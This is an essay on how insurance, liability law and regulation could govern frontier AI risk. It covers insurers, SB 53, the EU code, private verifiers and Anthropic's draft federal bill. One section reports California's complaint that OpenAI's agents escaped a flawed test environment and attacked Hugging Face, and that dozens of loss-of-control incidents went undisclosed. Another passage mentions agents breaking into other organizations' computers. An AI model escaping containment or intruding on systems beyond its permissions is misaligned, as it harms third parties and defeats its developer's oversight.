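Second, Trout asks whether the insurer has the means and the motive to make its customers more careful. This depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the competition the insurer faces.

Inspections rarely pay for themselves on small policies, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers struggle with harm that takes decades to appear, such as disease from asbestos, because the careless company may no longer exist when its premium should rise. They also struggle with deliberate attacks, because attackers adapt to new defences.

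Liability insurers can save money by preventing harm or by helping customers avoid legal responsibility for it. The second option is tempting because legal work sometimes costs less than safety engineering.

A lack of competition can help insurance make companies more careful, because a sole insurer keeps the benefit of its safety research, while competing insurers may each wait for another to pay for it. Specialist insurers and mutuals also tend to understand their customers better than general insurers do.

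### The example of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent for AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that it did little in more than two decades to reduce policyholders' exposure to attacks, and that insurers will probably do no better with many AI risks.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks from the start. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so the first policies covered little except breaches. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

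Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but not whether it had set it up properly. Brokers and customers resisted closer inspection, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose business to one that didn't. Insurers therefore based most premiums on the customer's revenue and industry, so a company that spent $1 million on better security might see no change in its premium.

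Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept investigators from recording or sharing their findings, in case a plaintiff obtained them. As a result, insurers' own files often don't show which safeguards a victim had in place. This is the strongest evidence in Schwarcz and Wolff's article, because insurers lowered the risk of a lawsuit in a way that probably raised the risk of another attack.

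In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but software companies and regulators promoted it during the same years, and nobody has measured how much insurers contributed.

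Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, when a single attack, NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums. But profits are poor evidence that insurance makes customers safer, because an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst losses while its customers suffer as many attacks as before.

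AI insurers can avoid some of these mistakes by testing systems from the start, but they will face the same pressure to keep inspections light. Cyber insurers tightened their requirements mainly after heavy losses, whereas insurers of catastrophic AI risk need strict requirements before a loss occurs.

### Fuel tanks, roofs and operating rooms

In some other industries, insurers have changed what their customers do. Michigan once had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, whatever the tank's condition. When the fund closed to new claims, owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for old tanks that were likely to leak. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that this switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Many owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks. The study is good evidence that insurance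 priced by risk prevents more leaks than free coverage, but it doesn't compare insured owners with uninsured ones.

Car insurance provides evidence on both sides. In one study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer. Another found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers carried insurance. The findings are compatible because most drivers in the second study were not monitored.

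#### FORTIFIED houses after Hurricane Sally

An American research institute funded by insurers created a building standard called FORTIFIED, which requires stronger roof fastenings and a sealed layer under the shingles. Its higher levels add protection for windows, doors and the frame. An independent evaluator must confirm that a house meets the standard.

After Hurricane Sally hit the Alabama coast in September 2020, researchers at the University of Alabama compared insurance claims from more than 40,000 houses in the two coastal counties. Depending on their certification level, FORTIFIED houses had 55 to 74 percent fewer claims than ordinary ones, and the claims were 14 to 40 percent smaller. The researchers estimated that insurers would have paid up to about three quarters less if every house had met the highest level.

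Some of the difference may have other causes. A new roof resists wind better than an old one, whatever standard it was built to, and people who pay for a FORTIFIED roof may also maintain their houses better. Researchers can adjust for a house's age and location but not easily for its owner's habits. Still, engineers can explain why the standard works, and the effect is large enough that these other causes are unlikely to account for all of it.

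The study provides less evidence about whether insurers would have spread the standard on their own. Alabama requires them to give discounts for FORTIFIED houses and offers homeowners grants of up to $10,000, and some of its coastal towns have written requirements similar to the standard's into their building codes. So although insurers developed a standard that works, much of homeowners' reason to adopt it came from the state.

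#### Anesthesia claims

Trout and colleagues also want AI insurers to learn from the Closed Claims Project, which they say helped bring about a sharp fall in anesthesia deaths. The American Society of Anesthesiologists began the project in the mid-1980s to study insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. In 1989 John Tinker and colleagues reported on about 1,100 of these claims from 17 insurers. Expert reviewers thought that better monitoring could have prevented 31.5 percent of the injuries. For nearly all of those injuries, the reviewers pointed to two devices, one that measures oxygen in the blood and one that measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

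The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes an injury look easier to prevent than it was. Harvard's teaching hospitals, which jointly own their insurer and adopted strict monitoring rules in 1985, provide a more direct test. The anesthesiologist John Eichhorn counted ten serious accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the rules and one among about 244,000 afterward. At the earlier rate, the second group would have had about three accidents, but there would still have been about a 17 percent chance of one or none, so the improvement could have been luck.

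Later research weakened the case for the monitors. A trial published in 1993 randomly assigned more than 20,000 patients to have their blood oxygen monitored or not. Staff noticed far more cases of low oxygen in the monitored patients, but those patients had no fewer complications overall. In 2006 the Closed Claims researchers themselves found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two devices. Better drugs and training may explain much of the decline.

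The insurers' clearest contribution was their files, which revealed a pattern that no single hospital had enough accidents to detect. Doctors analyzed the files and wrote the new rules. Even if AI insurers never become good at inspecting customers, they could contribute in the same way by sharing their claims data with outside researchers.

### Two AI cases

Trout's framework leads to different conclusions for an airline that uses an AI agent to serve customers and for a frontier developer whose model could cause a catastrophe.

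| | The airline's agent | The developer's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical loss | A few hundred dollars, many times a year | Billions of dollars, perhaps never |
| Who suffers it | Customers, who can complain or leave | Mostly strangers |
| The company's own reasons for care | Fairly strong | Weak during a race |
| What an insurer can learn | Error rates, from tests and complaints | Test results and safeguards, but almost nothing from past accidents |
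| The insurer's reason to inspect | Weak for a small policy | Strong if it covers billions, absent if it excludes the risk |
| Likely effect without a new law | Small, in either direction | Almost none, because too little cover is for sale |

The airline would notice if its AI agent gave out wrong refunds every day, and it would fix the fault to keep its customers and its money. An insurer might still help by testing the agent before the airline buys it, because a buyer can't easily judge a supplier's promises. But if the insurer relies on a questionnaire and pays for every error, the airline may check the agent less. A high enough deductible would prevent most of that. Trout sees little reason to make such insurance compulsory, since a market for it is already emerging.

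Insuring the developer could do more good, because the developer's incentives are further from what the public needs. An insurer with billions at stake could help a lot, but this is less likely to happen because insurers don't want to risk that much money.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy the cover, but its effect would depend heavily on the details. Trout predicts that if the law made thousands of developers and deployers each buy $100 million of general AI insurance from any insurer, insurers would compete on price, do little to study the risk in advance, and exclude weapons and infrastructure failures if allowed. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), so their incentives would not change.

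Trout would instead require only frontier developers to buy insurance, but with much higher limits, of about $2 billion or more, for specific catastrophic risks. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not exclude the named risks or be a captive owned by the developer it insures. Trout doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million, so the developers would have a strong reason to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If they didn't, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool that sells cover the ordinary market refuses to sell. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, partly because developers could lend a mutual their engineers.

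The price of insurance would probably do little to make a developer more careful. Cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year at 10 percent of the limit, the top of the range that insurers have suggested for smaller policies. Anthropic recently earned that much revenue in little more than a day. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover to a developer that could not legally operate without it. A mutual insurer is owned by the companies it insures, so it might hesitate to use that power against one of them, and its inspectors would need protection from pressure by members.

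With a $2 billion limit, the insurer also loses the same amount whether an accident causes $3 billion of damage or $300 billion, so it will favor precautions against the most likely accidents over precautions against the worst ones. Trout answers that measures against insurable catastrophes should make larger ones less likely too. That is plausible for better security and monitoring, which help against many dangers, but less so for a safeguard against one kind of weapon.

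#### The part liability plays

Insurers have no reason to prevent harm their customers aren't liable for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the state's draft, therefore argues that insurance probably won't work without liability.

In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by comparing the developer with the rest of its industry. A single insurer for all developers might therefore oppose a better safeguard, because once some developers adopted it, the others could look negligent. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, which shifts the insurer's interest from avoiding evidence of carelessness toward preventing harm.

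In 2024, Trout proposed strict liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap. Gabriel Weil also favors strict liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which courts already apply strict liability.

The two disagree about when insurance should pay. Weil wants it to start only after a developer has used up its own assets. A developer with $100 billion that caused a $10 billion accident would then pay the whole amount, whereas an ordinary $2 billion policy would reduce its bill to $8 billion plus the deductible. Weil's rule keeps the developer careful, but it gives an insurer little reason to inspect a rich developer whose policy will almost never pay. A large deductible is a reasonable compromise, because both the developer and the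 insurer then lose money in a serious accident.

Even full liability would give a developer little reason to pay for safety research that also helps its competitors. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI concludes that liability alone can't solve this problem, which is another argument for a mutual insurer.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects to broad strict liability because it makes people pay for insurance twice. Someone injured by an AI system may already have health insurance, but the company's liability insurance would cover the same injury, and customers would pay for that through higher prices. This is a good reason not to apply strict liability to everyday AI mistakes. It is a weaker reason in catastrophes, where losses could exceed most victims' own cover.

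Trout cites workers' compensation as a precedent for liability without fault. American states began to adopt it in the 1910s, making employers pay for injuries at work even when they were not to blame, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. That drop is weak evidence that the laws made work safer, because factories changed in many other ways in the same period. The economist Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose after states adopted such laws, perhaps because mine owners could not easily supervise the men underground. Clear liability seems to work best when the party that pays can control the danger, as an AI developer can when it decides what to train and release.

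#### Objections to a mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI risk for individual companies, since few insurers employ people who could audit a complex model. Trout replies that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. This is a good answer if somebody knows which safeguards work. Trout adds that even crude premiums, based on the size of a developer's operations, would discourage excessive growth. If those premiums amounted to only a day's revenue, however, they would have little effect on growth.

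Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout points out that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and that courts tend to award more against insured defendants. Trout also cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But those reforms concerned ordinary injuries, for which plaintiffs' lawyers are numerous and well organized. Victims of a future AI disaster have no such lobby, and a mutual would represent the wealthiest companies in the field.

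Legislators might also treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to regulate. Trout concedes that this danger is serious but notes that insurers sometimes test a rule that governments later adopt, as with airbags. In nuclear power, insurance and peer inspection worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. Compulsory insurance would be less likely to weaken the government if insurers had to share their inspection findings with a public agency, so that officials also learned about the technology.

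### How to tell whether an insurer is changing anything

Insurers will say that they make their customers safer, and some of the evidence they offer will be more convincing than the rest.

| Sign | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cover | A developer fixes a safeguard to get cover it needs for a release | A developer buys the same cover elsewhere or releases the model uninsured |
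| Prices | Two similar companies pay very different premiums because of their test results | Revenue and industry explain nearly all the difference |
| Inspections | Engineers test the running system, and return to see whether the company has fixed what they found | The company fills in a yearly questionnaire |
| Research | Insurers publish a study of safeguards and then require the ones that worked | Insurers sponsor a study that changes no policy |

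A price difference also has to be large enough to affect a company's decision. If a safeguard costs $2 million a year and saves $50,000 in premiums, a company that installs it probably had another reason.

Claims can fall because companies have fewer accidents, but also because an insurer added exclusions, raised deductibles or lost risky customers. A researcher could separate these explanations by counting all incidents, including those no policy paid for, at the same companies before and after an insurer introduced a requirement. If an insurer began requiring staff approval for large refunds in January and the rule worked, wrong refunds should then fall more at its customers than at similar companies without the rule.

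## Turning company practice into law

A developer can change insurers, leave an industry forum or rewrite its own policy, but it can't opt out of a law. Most proposals for AI laws still leave part of the work to companies or private experts, who know the technology better than officials do.

| Approach | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | What a breach costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish and follow their own frameworks | Each company, on topics the law lists | The state, mainly from company documents | Up to $1 million per violation in California | SB 53 in force; New York's RAISE Act from January 1, 2027 |
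| Endorse a jointly written code | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | The European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU code, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| License private verifiers | The verifiers, to meet goals the government sets | The verifiers, under government supervision | Loss of the certificate and whatever depends on it | Proposals only, for frontier AI |
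| Reward compliance with legal protection | Usually a standards body | A court, after someone sues | Loss of the protection | Ohio's 2018 data security law |
| Block dangerous models | Lawmakers or an agency | An agency, sometimes with a court | Sales lost while the model is unavailable | US export controls in June 2026 |

Lawmakers can combine these approaches. The EU, for instance, endorses a code, and the Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

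### From company policy to statute

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework began as a company practice. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily in September 2023, and other companies promised to do the same in Seoul the following May. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The experts favored transparency in their report, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 1, 2026, the law has allowed fines for large frontier developers that publish no framework or break their own.

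Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. Disclosure would at least give lawmakers evidence for better rules later. By June 2026, when he published the essay, he thought that evidence had arrived and binding rules should follow.

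SB 53 turned a voluntary commitment into a legal duty but let each company decide what to commit to. A developer has to describe its thresholds, but it can set them as high as it likes. It can also change them, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's own policy requires publication sooner, by the day a change takes effect.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late. The same delay could now violate California law if a company's framework promises tests every three months, but not if it promises only "regular" tests. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a few minimum requirements that apply whatever the company has promised.

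This kind of wording led to a dispute in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. An official who wanted to penalize OpenAI would first have had to establish what the company had committed to do.

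New York's RAISE Act is largely similar to California's law, but it has higher fines for repeat violations and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Amodei lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as a third state transparency measure that Anthropic supported.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's most prominent enforcement action against an AI developer relies on laws much older than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over its agents' attack in July on the AI platform Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

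California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

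The older laws probably suit this case better. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, while SB 53 provides for fines.

The fines under those laws depend on what the court counts as a violation. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. California courts counted each piece of misleading marketing when they ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million over its pelvic mesh implants.

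The 80 incidents may matter more than the money. The state learned of them through an investigation that included a subpoena (a legal demand for information) on September 30. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's voluntary reports had left out about two thirds of them. The state would probably have missed those incidents even with a disclosure law if it had no investigators.

### Europe's jointly written code

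The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act does not explain in detail how to do this, so 13 independent experts drafted a code of practice with advice from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. They published it in July 2025, and the European Commission endorsed it the next month.

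A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act. Under the code's safety chapter, it writes a framework, assesses each model and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing the model in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the act. Meta still has to comply with the act and show its compliance in another way.

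Joint drafting makes the rules more specific than SB 53, and a company can't weaken them by editing its own policy. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Fines can also be much larger. A developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.8 billion in Europe, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

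It is too early to judge whether the EU code works, because the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on August 2, 2026. The code describes what its drafters considered good practice in mid-2025, before agents caused the incidents of 2026. The Commission can have it revised, but a large drafting process may be too slow to keep up.

### Private verifiers and legal protection

An independent verification organization is a private body, licensed by the government, that checks whether AI companies meet a safety standard. Amodei calls a similar idea "regulatory markets." Suppose a legislature sets the goal that no model should give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. Private organizations would propose ways to test for this, and an agency would license those with adequate methods. A developer would hire a licensed organization to test its model and certify the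 model if it passed. The agency would inspect the verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that did poor work.

Such organizations could pay engineers more than a government agency can and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. They could compete to find better methods, but because developers would choose and pay them, they could just as easily compete to be lenient.

If certification is voluntary, developers need a reason to seek it. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Ohio already has a similar law for data security, which gives businesses that follow a recognized standard a defence if customers sue them for negligence after a breach.

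An invented example shows both the appeal of this reward and its danger. A developer expects to pay $100 million a year for accidents. To get a certificate, it has to spend $20 million on precautions that prevent a fifth of the damage, so without legal protection it would only break even. If the certificate makes it immune from lawsuits, it spends $20 million to avoid paying $100 million, so it will certainly get one. But its victims then bear the remaining $80 million. The developer also has no reason to spend another $10 million to prevent $40 million of that damage, because it would not have to pay for the damage anyway.

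A weaker reward would avoid most of this problem. The law could presume that a certified developer was careful but let victims prove otherwise, or protect it only from punitive damages. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." His position is probably the right default for catastrophic risks, since nobody yet knows which certificate would be reliable enough to justify protection from liability.

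### Blocking a model without published rules

The US government has already blocked frontier models, although Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly created no licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

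An October analysis in Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for 19 days will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request, so in practice it needs the government's approval. But it cannot look up what its model has to pass, how long the decision will take or how to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

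"Licensing" may be too strong a word for two known cases, since other developers may have released models without asking. But whatever the system is called, the lack of published rules is a problem. Officials could favor one company over another without outsiders knowing. The secrecy also weakens safety, because developers can't prepare for a test they know nothing about, whereas an airplane maker can read the safety standards its plane must meet.

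Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the June intervention terribly ad hoc and thinks it permanently damaged relations with American allies. He still wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it later, through a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. An agency could, for example, halt a model for two weeks and then have to persuade a judge. If the agency was wrong, the developer would lose two weeks of sales, but a dangerous model left available for those two weeks might do permanent damage.

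### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed mandatory testing, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington.

Four months later, a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked to Politico, and it looked considerably weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

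The figures come from California's SB 53, where they help define the catastrophic risks that a company must assess and disclose. The draft instead used them to determine when the government could act. The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" are more restrictive than the threshold of fifty casualties, which is not high for a catastrophe. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths has an expected toll of 1,000, but a judge might well find that a disaster with those odds was not imminent.

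Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raises three other objections. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, with no license and no standards to meet. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without letting the department write stricter standards later.

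Hashim also thinks the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced with others in July. That bill would also override state frontier laws, but its evaluators would have to meet licensing requirements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the bill's duties would grow with the size of the developer.

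Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that the company would revise the section on state laws and that it might be time to reconsider the threshold. He defended the courts' role by arguing that the power to halt a model is open to abuse, and compared that role to emergency court orders against dangerous workplaces. He also pointed out that the government would keep its export controls and national security powers. This weakens the headline claim in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* that only the Commerce Department could have stopped a model.

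Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse after June. But Mowshowitz replies that a workplace accident is limited in scale, whereas losing control of an AI system may be impossible to undo. He adds that the evaluator, whom the developer would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. That is a serious weakness, because officials would have to prove an imminent danger.

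On December 7 Amodei distanced himself from parts of the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he said congressional offices had asked for legislative language and his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document. He had not read it. He called the language on state laws too broad but said the company's position had not changed.

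His account is plausible, because the draft lets evaluators certify themselves, while his June proposal called for evaluators whom the government would authorize and inspect. But it is hard to reconcile with the statement an Anthropic spokesperson gave Politico in October, which said the bill represented the company's framework and called its policies "sensible." If he wants lawmakers to trust his company's proposals, he should probably read them before they reach Congress.

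### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, a week before he disowned parts of the draft, Amodei published five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes each one.

- Developers would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
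- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
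- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last principle, Amodei had considered capping the computing power that companies use to research new capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards, because this rewards developers for making models safer. Parekh notes that combining this approach with the power to stop training comes close to a license to train.

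| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies or third parties they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| What the government can stop | A model's release or use | Training, internal use and release |
| When it can act | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
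| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | States may go further in most areas |
| Pace of progress | No general limit | A waiting period and limits tied to capability |

The principles are much stronger than the draft but much less complete. Amodei does not define an unacceptable risk or name the agency that would decide, and most criticism of the draft concerned these points. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for limits on how capable AI becomes. Parekh points out that the essay did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

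Any federal AI law would be hard to pass. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and their Senate leaders call AI a top priority. But President Trump could veto a bill, and an override needs two thirds of each chamber. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

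### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to their advantage. David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture and has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more than large companies.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose testing, evaluators and reports cost a developer $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace, but 10 percent for a company with $500 million in revenue.

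The strictest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but the testing rule in Amodei's June essay depended only on the computing power used for a model. A start-up or open-source group with little revenue could therefore have to pay for the same tests as Anthropic. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the government pay for smaller developers' tests, while still blocking models that fail. Exempting them from testing would be worse, since a dangerous model does as much damage whoever trained it.

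Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite. They think its draft protected the company by making it hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, wrote that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The leaked text supports this charge better than it supports Sacks's. Its court test would have helped any developer that wanted to release a dangerous model, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that might have one.

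Amodei's main reply is that voluntary rules are worse. Stanton reports his argument that a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone, even if all the others behaved safely. He accepts that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's version is the right one. Legislators can judge each clause by whether it would still make sense if a competitor had proposed it. Embedded evaluators and a waiting period pass that test fairly easily, but self-certified evaluators do not.

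### Fixed rules or rules that follow practice

A fixed rule is easy to apply but goes out of date. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If developers get three times as much out of each unit of computing every year, then in 2027 they will need about 10²⁵ operations to train a model with the same abilities as one that took 10²⁶ in 2025, and the new model will fall below the threshold. California's SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though the legislature has to adopt them.

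A law can instead require developers to follow the best current practice. The requirement then changes with the technology, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about with working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but an American court held the owner responsible in 1932, reasoning that an entire industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

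Letting an agency update the tests within limits the legislature sets seems the best compromise. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI told Hashim that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve. The leaked draft would have left every improvement to Congress, which took no final vote on frontier AI in the months when AI agents were breaking into other organizations' computers.

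### One national rule or many

Developers prefer a single national rule because they sell the same model everywhere, and fifty different reporting deadlines would cost them money without making anyone safer. But states have acted when Congress has not. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), in which time several generations of models could appear.

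Anthropic's position on state AI laws has shifted. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company asked Congress to leave these laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards, which would leave states free to go further in most areas even after Congress acted.

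Cimino cited nuclear power and high-risk medical devices as precedents for national rules, but the two left victims with very different rights to sue. In 1984 the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law against a plutonium plant, even though the federal government regulated nuclear safety. In 2008 the Court ruled that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a device that federal regulators had individually approved. An AI law that overrides state rules should therefore specify whether victims can still sue.

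Congress could make some procedures uniform, such as the form and deadline for incident reports, and leave the rest to the states. This would spare companies duplicate work and still let any state demand stronger safeguards. The same approach could work between countries. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law.

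### How to keep verifiers strict

If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict verifier loses customers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects that verifiers under the leaked draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft barred developers from making payment depend on the results, but that would not have helped much, because a developer could hire a different verifier the next year.

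The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's preferred model, has had a similar problem. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the flight control system involved in the crashes.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers better evidence on what keeps verifiers honest. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors reported only 7 percent of factories as over the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually were. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator then assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of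 the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model would help a terrorist. But the method suits AI well. A government could collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign a licensed verifier to each model, and have a public laboratory repeat some of the tests.

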